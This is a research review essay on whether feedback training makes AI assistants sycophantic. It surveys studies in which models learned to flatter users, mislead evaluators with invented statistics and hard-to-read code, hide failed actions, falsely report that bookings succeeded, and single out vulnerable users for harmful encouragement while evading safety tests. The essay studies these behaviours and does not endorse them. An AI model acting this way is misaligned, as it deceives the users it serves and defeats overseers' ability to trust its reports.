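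This argument is sound, but it covers only the gain from predictability. People also differ in how easily they are pleased, and the example of the generous rater shows that an assistant could gain from making them easier to please. Tests based on invented biographies would never detect such a change because they involve no real user.

A second doubt is whether the reward causes much of the agreement. *AI Deception* reports that additional reinforcement learning did not make models more sycophantic, while larger models were more sycophantic than smaller ones. It suggests that sycophancy may be sophisticated imitation, since people often agree with each other in the text models learn from, and more capable models reproduce this better. If imitation were the whole explanation, an assistant would flatter people without any incentive to do so, and the comparison with recommenders would fail.

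Imitating agreement probably isn't the whole explanation for sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". An existing tendency to imitate agreement would not explain the sudden change, though feedback may have amplified that tendency.

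#### Who gives the ratings

Many of the people who rate answers are paid annotators, and the model has no information about which of them will rate a given answer. They may not share the opinion in the prompt or care whether the assistant agrees with it. Even if an answer did change an annotator, the users who later talk to the assistant would be different people. Russell's recommender, by contrast, keeps serving the person it changes, so her later clicks can make up for any it lost while changing her.

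Carroll and colleagues accept part of this. They write that when a third-party annotator gives the feedback, the direct incentive is to influence the annotator, not the user in the conversation. They add that this may sometimes also mean influencing the user, but leave the details to future work.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that a model doesn't need to know who someone is to exploit her. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the prompt signals, and that signal is available whoever wrote the prompt. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models learned to use cues in users' background information to identify the 2% who were vulnerable to manipulation, and behaved appropriately with the rest. But those simulated users gave the feedback themselves, so the result shows what could happen when companies train on their users' reactions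 and is weaker evidence about training on annotators' feedback.

Some companies do use such reactions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI as saying it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a language model that its developers optimised for social engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 development cycles in 15 months. The argument from anonymous annotators is therefore strong for standard RLHF but weaker for products like these.

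#### What a frozen reward model prevents

During the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, a reward model with fixed parameters usually scores the assistant's answers, and no human reads most of them. If no people are involved, the assistant can't discover by trial and error that changing them raises its score.

This is an obstacle to Russell's mechanism, but it doesn't undo earlier persuasion. If annotators chose answers because a confident tone persuaded them, the reward model has learned to score that tone highly, and the assistant will learn to produce it.

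Freezing can also create its own problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot with a personalised reward model fitted to the current preferences of a user, Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, later training rewards the chatbot for encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Refitting the reward model may not help, because the chatbot may by then have kept Charlie from changing, so he will sincerely express the same preferences.

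Retraining also restores the connection between influencing users and being rewarded for it. If a company collects new ratings every month from people who have been using the assistant, an assistant that made them easier to please in March can score better in April. The reward arrives after a month instead of a few minutes, and falls outside any single training run. But selection between successive versions could still favour the assistant that changed its users, much as it did among the programs in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

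#### Ratings of a single answer

Ordinary RLHF rewards one answer at a time, so it resembles the objective that leaves natural Bob alone. It should discourage any strategy that displeases people at first to get better ratings later.

But a short horizon still allows a system to influence people in ways that please them immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement today but makes people disillusioned with the service, so they engage less in future. A system that considers only the present click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

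OpenAI said of the GPT-4o update that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time, which makes flattery sound like clickbait. If that explanation is right, optimizing over a longer period would reduce flattery. In Russell's example, however, the longer period is the reason that changing users increases the recommender's reward. This seems to me the best argument for treating the two as separate failures.

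Training a chatbot for long-term return visits would discourage flattery only if people eventually tire of it. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, summarises a study whose participants said they were more likely to return to a flattering assistant for advice. If they do return, a company that trains for return visits will reward flattery over long periods as well as short ones.

A system can also learn to optimise for long-term results without anyone designing it to plan. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that choose each video by its predicted effect on the length of the whole session. Each choice is a single step, but the prediction depends on what the system will recommend next. Engineers who repeatedly deploy the system, record new sessions and refit the predictions are carrying out the two alternating steps of a standard reinforcement learning method. With accurate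 enough predictions, the system converges on the best long-horizon policy. Real systems may fall well short of this because their predictions are less accurate and users' behaviour changes. The same reasoning would apply to an assistant that chose answers by the predicted chance of a return visit.

#### Whether developers can correct it

Flattery is easier to see than a slow change in someone's tastes, because anyone can read the transcript. Schneier considers flattery a design decision by companies rather than something inherent in chatbots, although he also fears a repeat of the mistakes made with social media. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update soon after releasing it.

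The same episode shows how developers can miss the problem. In a later account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI said its automated tests generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and Willison faults the company for overruling them because of the other results. Companies may also have little reason to look harder. Fortune quotes researchers who found that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement".

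Being able to correct a fault is weak evidence of what caused it. A company could also rewrite a recommender's objective if it noticed the harm and was willing to lose the clicks.

### Where the evidence could decide

The comparison holds only if feedback is a cause of the agreement. Researchers can test this by comparing models before and after training and by examining which answers people choose. They also have to separate deserved agreement from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) does this by labelling each user's claim for its validity, stakes and how open the question is.

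It also matters whether stronger training on approval leads models from agreeing with users to deceiving and manipulating them. If it does, flattery looks like an early stage of the failure Russell described; otherwise, the resemblance is much weaker. Williams and colleagues acknowledge in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* that earlier work on language models had documented only relatively mild sycophancy.

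The answer may differ between products, depending on whether companies train them on their own users' reactions and how long they wait before measuring those reactions. A model trained once on annotators' choices has little opportunity to be rewarded for changing its users, but the opportunity is much greater if a company regularly retrains the model to bring people back.

Finally, flattery has to change the people who receive it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that even one conversation with a sycophantic assistant made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. That is evidence of influence, but Russell's mechanism also requires that the people the assistant has changed then rate it more highly or use it more than they otherwise would have.

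## Does human feedback teach assistants to agree with users?

Since 2022, researchers have compared models before and after training on human feedback and studied which answers raters prefer. The results differ between models and between sets of ratings.

### Early evidence

The biography test described earlier comes from Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). Each question had two possible answers, so a model that ignored the biography would match the user's views about half the time. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that large models matched those views far more often, both before and after RLHF.

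In 2023, however, the blogger nostalgebraist gave Perez's questions about language research to several OpenAI base models, which had learned only to continue text. They agreed with the user only about 53% to 57% of the time. Some of OpenAI's instruction-trained models agreed much more often.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) moved from multiple-choice questions to more ordinary requests, testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When asked to comment on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, the assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They also backed down when the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer,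 even if he added that he was really not sure. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed it as that poet's work, although they could name the real poet if asked.

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so these tests could not show whether feedback was the cause. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset in which crdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a model of the raters' choices:

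P(answer A preferred to answer B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature matters to raters. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors of which answer a rater chose, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. Even a six-point effect matters, because training can turn a small preference among raters into a strong tendency in the assistant, as in the earlier example of longer answers.

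Optimizing for a reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 in best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing N to 32 made an earlier Claude model less likely to accept users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes about poets. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave more biased comments and repeated users' mistakes more often. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which the researchers took as a sign that earlier training had contributed.

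"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also used 266 misconceptions to compare polished answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model preferred the polished endorsement to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the user's error, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the false beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so those who chose an endorsement had probably found it convincing, which is closer to being misled than to choosing an answer that matched their beliefs.

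### Agreement before the preference stage

To find out when sycophancy appears, outsiders need the intermediate versions of a model, which few developers release. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three small models for which these versions are available. Each went through pretraining on general text, then supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then a preference stage in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the percentage of answers on Perez's test that agreed with the user.

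| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After the preference stage | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Most of the increase in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 came before the preference stage, though that stage added about 7 points for Tülu 3. OLMo 3's largest increase came after that stage, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where the reward did not depend on anyone's approval.

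In two more tests, Yang and colleagues measured how often models drop correct answers under pushback and how readily they validate people who ask for personal advice. Across the nine combinations of model and test, the preference stage raised sycophancy in four, by 4.2 points on average. In the other five, it made no difference or lowered sycophancy.

The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing and measured how strongly the training data produced it. An average fine-tuning example produced the pattern about as strongly as an average preference example, and the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. But within the preference data, the preferred answers produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones in all three model families. The preference stage seems to push models towards agreement, even if most of the agreement is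 already there before it begins.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached a different conclusion about one of the same models. They asked OLMo 3 factual questions that it could answer correctly and then challenged its answers. The model gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after the preference stage. Differences between the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, including invented citations or arguments, and the fine-tuned model already scored 60.5% on their test, which left less room for an increase.

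Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers in the preference data. In about half of the roughly 260,000 pairs, the "better" answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the "worse" one from a much smaller model in the same family. The large model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. OLMo 3 seems to have learned this habit along with other differences between the two models, even though the researchers found only 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact and none in which the assistant wrongly gave in. Training only on the pairs that compared these two models produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the figure fell to 0.6%.

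No person had chosen between those answers. An AI judge selected most of OLMo 3's remaining pairs, and Tülu 3's preference data also came from an AI judge. Results from these models are therefore much stronger evidence about preference training than about human raters. But they don't rule out that human raters contributed to sycophancy. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had already been through preference training.

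### Deferring and backing down

Some of the dispute over base models comes from treating two behaviours as one. Yao and colleagues separated them by testing 13 versions of open models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. One test put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, and the other had the user object after the model had answered.

They also separated how strongly a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose two models prefer the right answer to a wrong one, the first with odds of 73 to 27 and the second with odds of 95 to 5, which are leads of about 1 and 3 in log-odds. If a user suggests the wrong answer and this moves both models toward it by 2, only the first changes its answer. Training after pretraining multiplied such leads by 2 to 20. A released assistant can therefore look less sycophantic than its base model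 while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

Every base model Yao and colleagues tested already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly kept that ranking. Merely mentioning an option produced between half and all of the shift that a professor's statement did, so some of the effect did not depend on the speaker's authority.

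When users simply objected, however, the base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave them up more often than its base did. If the user named an alternative, several released models gave up their firmest answers almost as readily as their weakest ones. The tendency to back down was already present after fine-tuning, and the preference stage then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, an earlier member of the OLMo family.

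By contrast, Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 saved versions of 30 model lineages and found that most backed down before any post-training. They used moral questions and wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, whereas Yao and colleagues challenged correct factual answers that the models had given on their own. A model may be less likely to stick to a verdict that it would not have given.

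Huang and Cai also found that training data could change the behaviour abruptly. They measured how much an opposing opinion raises the chance that a model changes its verdict. In OLMo 3, this measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just as the developers introduced instruction-style text. Across lineages, later training raised the measure in some models and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11. But later training largely determined which questions a model gave in on. The version of Tülu 3 saved after its preference stage predicted well which questions the final model would give in on, while a model trained differently from the same base predicted them poorly.

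Feedback is therefore not the only source of agreement, and in these open models preference training is often not the main one. This does not explain how human ratings could strengthen the tendency, or under what conditions.

### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, answers this mathematically. The central result is that training raises agreement with false claims if agreeing answers earn enough reward compared with corrections. Under the idealised form of RLHF, training reweights the answers that the starting model would have given:

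new share of an answer ∝ old share × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of optimisation. It is the reciprocal of the β in the drift penalty described earlier, so a larger value here moves the model further.

Suppose a user states a false claim, and 30% of the starting model's answers endorse it while 70% correct it. The reward model gives every endorsement 1.0 and every correction 0.5, and β is 2. The two weights are

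- endorsing: 0.3 × e^(2 × 1.0) ≈ 2.22
- correcting: 0.7 × e^(2 × 0.5) ≈ 1.90

Endorsements now make up 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90), or about 54%, of answers. If β were 4, they would make up 76%. If the scores were swapped and β stayed at 2, the same training would reduce endorsements to about 14%.

The effect also depends on the starting model. If only 1% of its answers endorsed the claim, the original rewards would raise that to less than 3%. RLHF has little to amplify when a model already rarely endorses false claims, so the agreement that comes from pretraining and fine-tuning matters more.

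Under strong optimisation, a type of response can become more common even if its average score is lower. For example, if nine in ten endorsements score 0, the tenth is unusually charming and scores 3, and every correction scores 0.5, then corrections have the higher average. But with β at 2, training still raises the share of endorsements from 30% to about 87%, because it concentrates on the few responses with very high scores.

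The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. A reward model would learn a gap of 0.5, as in the first example, if raters chose agreement 62% of the time. More generally, the gap depends on the average log-odds of their choices, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. If raters chose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they would choose it in 54% of comparisons overall. The reward model would still give corrections a slightly higher average score.

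The researchers also derive a penalty to subtract from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. In the first example, a penalty of 0.5 makes the two scores equal and restores the original 30%. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible. To apply it, developers need software that can recognise endorsement, including endorsement through hints and omissions, and under strong training the model may learn to exploit that software's mistakes. They didn't test the penalty in practice.

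It does test the amplification. The researchers took a set of factual questions, each with a user's mistaken opinion attached. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then applied best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, to a fine-tuned model. Increasing N increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. A version of the model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned version.

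On most of the prompts, the reward favoured correcting the user. The researchers conjecture that the bias towards agreement is worst when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that supports it. An independent rater is less likely to share that mistake but may still choose the kinder answer out of sympathy for the user.

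### What raters prefer

Researchers at Meta examined the ratings themselves in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, dated October 2026. They used an AI grader on three datasets to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. HH-RLHF, part of which Sharma and colleagues had analysed, records the choices of crowdworkers who picked answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena records the votes of visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment records the choices of annotators in five countries.

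For each dataset, they calculated the percentage of comparisons in which the more validating answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less validating answer was preferred. The table gives this difference in percentage points, overall and for several kinds of claim.

| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
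| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The Meta researchers call the overall preference weak, partly because the two answers were often equally validating. When one answer was more validating, people chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

Much of this preference was for warranted agreement. People liked having correct factual claims confirmed, and a reward model that learned this would have learned something useful. The invalid moral claims are a better test of flattery. On those claims, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred validation, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it.

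The first of those results fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, since Chatbot Arena's voters do that. The overall figures fit it less well, because HH-RLHF shows the larger preference. The datasets also differ in their questions, instructions to raters and the models that wrote the answers. A proper test would collect ratings of the same answers from the people who wrote the prompts and from people who didn't.

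Together, the two papers support the claim that human ratings make an assistant more sycophantic if they lead the reward model to score agreeing with false claims above correcting them. Otherwise, the same training makes the assistant less sycophantic. The outcome depends on who does the rating and what users tend to be wrong about, so "people like flattery" is too simple an explanation.

A reward model trained on many correct claims followed by popular agreeing answers may learn to favor agreement in general, even when a user is wrong. The Meta researchers raise this possibility but didn't train a model on any of the three datasets. The amplification paper starts from finished reward models and doesn't trace their bias back to particular raters. Neither study traces the whole process from raters' choices to an assistant's flattery, so the size of the effect in commercial assistants remains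 unknown. OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for its flattering GPT-4o update, which suggests that the effect can sometimes be large.

### Agreement without human ratings

The same Meta researchers tested whether an AI judge, with no human raters involved, could teach an assistant to agree with users. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, from a catalogue of 3,602 because these were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus, which had not been told about sycophancy, then wrote a marking scheme for each value. Its scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, each value also had a second scheme that favoured its opposite.

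The researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps under each scheme. Those trained to show the value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests, compared with 36.93% for those trained towards its opposite. The gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points at the end, when it ran in the same direction for all 20 values. Compared with a neutral judge, the increase was about 2 points. For 20 values picked at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. The experiment shows that a well-meant marking scheme can teach some flattery, though the effect was small even for values chosen to produce it.

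Friendliness can have a stronger effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote assistants' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, without using any ratings or rewards.

On questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, even without a false belief. Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable.

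Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the training on three of the models with the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth, or something that came with it, was the cause. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. The researchers suspect that people who write warmly also tend to be reluctant to contradict others, and that models learn the two together.

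A rater who prefers friendly answers might therefore make an assistant more sycophantic without ever preferring agreement to the truth. Ibrahim and colleagues did not show this, because they did not train on ratings. Their models were also finished assistants before the experiment began, so earlier feedback may have shaped how they responded to the new training.

An assistant can also become more agreeable without further training. In the last part of *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the Meta researchers gave 14 models messages from particular fictional users, written to invite undeserved agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A profile of a different person made little difference. The length of the added text did not explain the increase, since a long series of unrelated science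 and mathematics questions lowered the rate by 1.45 points.

The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. Conversations that revealed something personal raised agreement by about 2 points even without a profile, and even when they came from a different user. The people were invented and the messages were designed to be difficult, so these results don't show how often a deployed assistant with memory flatters its users.

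They do show that matching can get worse as an assistant learns more about someone, even if that person doesn't reward it and her views don't change. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus.

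## Does training on approval lead to deception and manipulation?

Several experiments have tested whether training on approval leads language models to go beyond repeating users' opinions and mislead or change them. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define manipulation as covertly exploiting weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, and deception as manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. They call deception strategic when a system that can give true answers selectively gives false ones where its rewards or instructions favour them. This definition depends only on how behaviour varies with the reward, so researchers can apply it without deciding whether a chatbot has intentions.

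### Convincing raters of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that a small model gave before and after RLHF. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers used 250 questions for each task and paid more for correct judgements.

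For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

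| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the mistakes were.

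The trained model was better at defending its mistakes. It invented statistics that evaluators found persuasive, while the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and faulty ones could still pass every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs, so they weren't trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and people fell for its remaining mistakes far less often.

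These results show evaluators being misled. Like the people watching the robot hand, they wanted the same thing throughout but misjudged whether they were getting it.

The reading experiment has a serious flaw, which Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The training code cut each story down to its opening, and GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was too short to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models were not given any of the story. A model trained under those conditions can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original training, the model came to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

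The critics then gave the full story to both the assistant and the reward model, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, yet its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

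Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is true of much real work, but their paper presents the set-up as standard RLHF and doesn't mention the cuts. The reading results show what training can do when neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth, and they are much weaker evidence about RLHF in which both do. The criticism weakens the programming result less. About a third of those problems were also missing some of their text, but the reward was based on running the code, and it agreed with human evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other.

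Lang, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) that evaluators who reason sensibly can still reward the appearance of success if they see only part of what happened. In their example, an assistant installs software and can keep error messages out of the log that the evaluator reads. Suppose she values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −10 and no attempt at 0. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so she rates an empty log at 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. Hiding the failure is therefore rated 3 points higher than showing it, although it is really 5 points worse. It keeps a higher rating as long as she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 50%. Lang and colleagues also prove that if such ratings favour some other behaviour over the truly best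 one, that behaviour must make the evaluator overestimate the results more, sacrifice real value to stop her underestimating them, or both.

Evaluators can also lack information because they give their ratings too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small models as shopping assistants, with a larger language model playing the customers. The assistant could see every product's features, but the customers could not. A customer's utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if her purchase lacked the feature she needed. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, a customer who needed an 8K television and paid $1,000 when the cheapest one cost $800 had a utility of 0.8.

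Liang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant on customers' ratings. When customers rated it straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction, but their average utility fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case the assistant falsely claimed that two products met a customer's need for 8K resolution. When customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the assistant, training raised both satisfaction and utility. Liang and colleagues report that this method also left real participants in an online study better off and more satisfied.

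Delaying the rating works here because the customer still wants an 8K screen after the purchase and can see that she didn't get one. If the assistant had persuaded her that resolution doesn't matter, she would be content with the wrong television, and a later rating would be no more reliable than an early one. Delayed feedback counters deception, but it also gives a system that can change what people want more time to do so.

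### Training on users' thumbs

Williams and colleagues ran experiments on ratings from the users themselves. They call it feedback gaming when a chatbot uses harmful means to get good ratings from people who are open to such influence. This includes convincing a rater that a wrong answer is right, as well as encouraging someone's drug use because she will be grateful for the support.

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In each round, users simulated by language models talked with the current version and rated it. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated thumbs down, then trained the model on them with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs of answers to the same prompt. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising. In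 this loop, the model's effect on users influences the ratings it learns from, which doesn't happen when training against a frozen reward model.

The researchers wrote scenarios of four kinds. The last column of the table sorts what the model learned into matching, misleading and changing.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage it and leave out the consequences | Matching |
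| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | Matching |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of her sight | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk her out of the trip | Misleading, sometimes changing |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it | Misleading and changing |

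The starting model behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations and in often agreeing with users about politics. It was not guided towards harmful answers and found them only through random variation in its responses. Even so, they appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour under the same kind of training.

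In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded encouragement. The researchers considered this unrealistic, so they divided the users into two groups. A language model wrote background details suggesting that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Only the gullible or dependent users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement.

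Training would teach a chatbot to treat the two groups differently if, for example, most users rated responsible advice 0.7 on average and harmful encouragement 0.1, while the exploitable 2% rated them 0.3 and 0.9.

- Responsible advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.692
- Encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116
- Encouragement for the exploitable 2% only: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.704

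Targeting raises the average rating across all users by only 0.012, which a company watching that average could easily overlook. But it triples the rating from each exploitable user, and a model that can recognise those users learns from their conversations separately.

When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model learned to recognise them, encouraging their harmful plans while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could do this even when the users' backgrounds did not describe anyone as gullible, so other differences between the groups were enough to tell them apart. This is still matching, because the exploitable users already wanted encouragement. But it is much more dangerous than agreeing with someone about gun control, and the model does it only with the people it is most likely to harm.

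### Safety data, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's results on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

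The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the model produced plainly harmful answers after training on borderline ones the filter had let through.

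After filtering, the model in the booking setting stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This harm is harder to notice than a false confirmation, which the traveller discovers at the airport, because a user who has changed her mind about going sees nothing to complain about and the conversation looks like ordinary advice.

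Standard tests often failed to detect the harm even without these remedies. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on a test for toxic language. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the differences disappeared. General tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful answers, so developers have to check conversations like the training conversations, which outsiders usually can't see.

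Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers asked the therapy model to reason in private before answering, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading her situation. During training the model had answered without this reasoning, so the reasoning had never been rewarded.

### Siding with the grader

The most recent evidence comes from a much larger model rewarded by an automated grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes a model more inclined to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. This is hard to observe because the grader usually rewards what the user wants.

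The researchers separated the two by training copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The measure is

(share using single quotes when the grader likes them) − (share using single quotes when the users like them)

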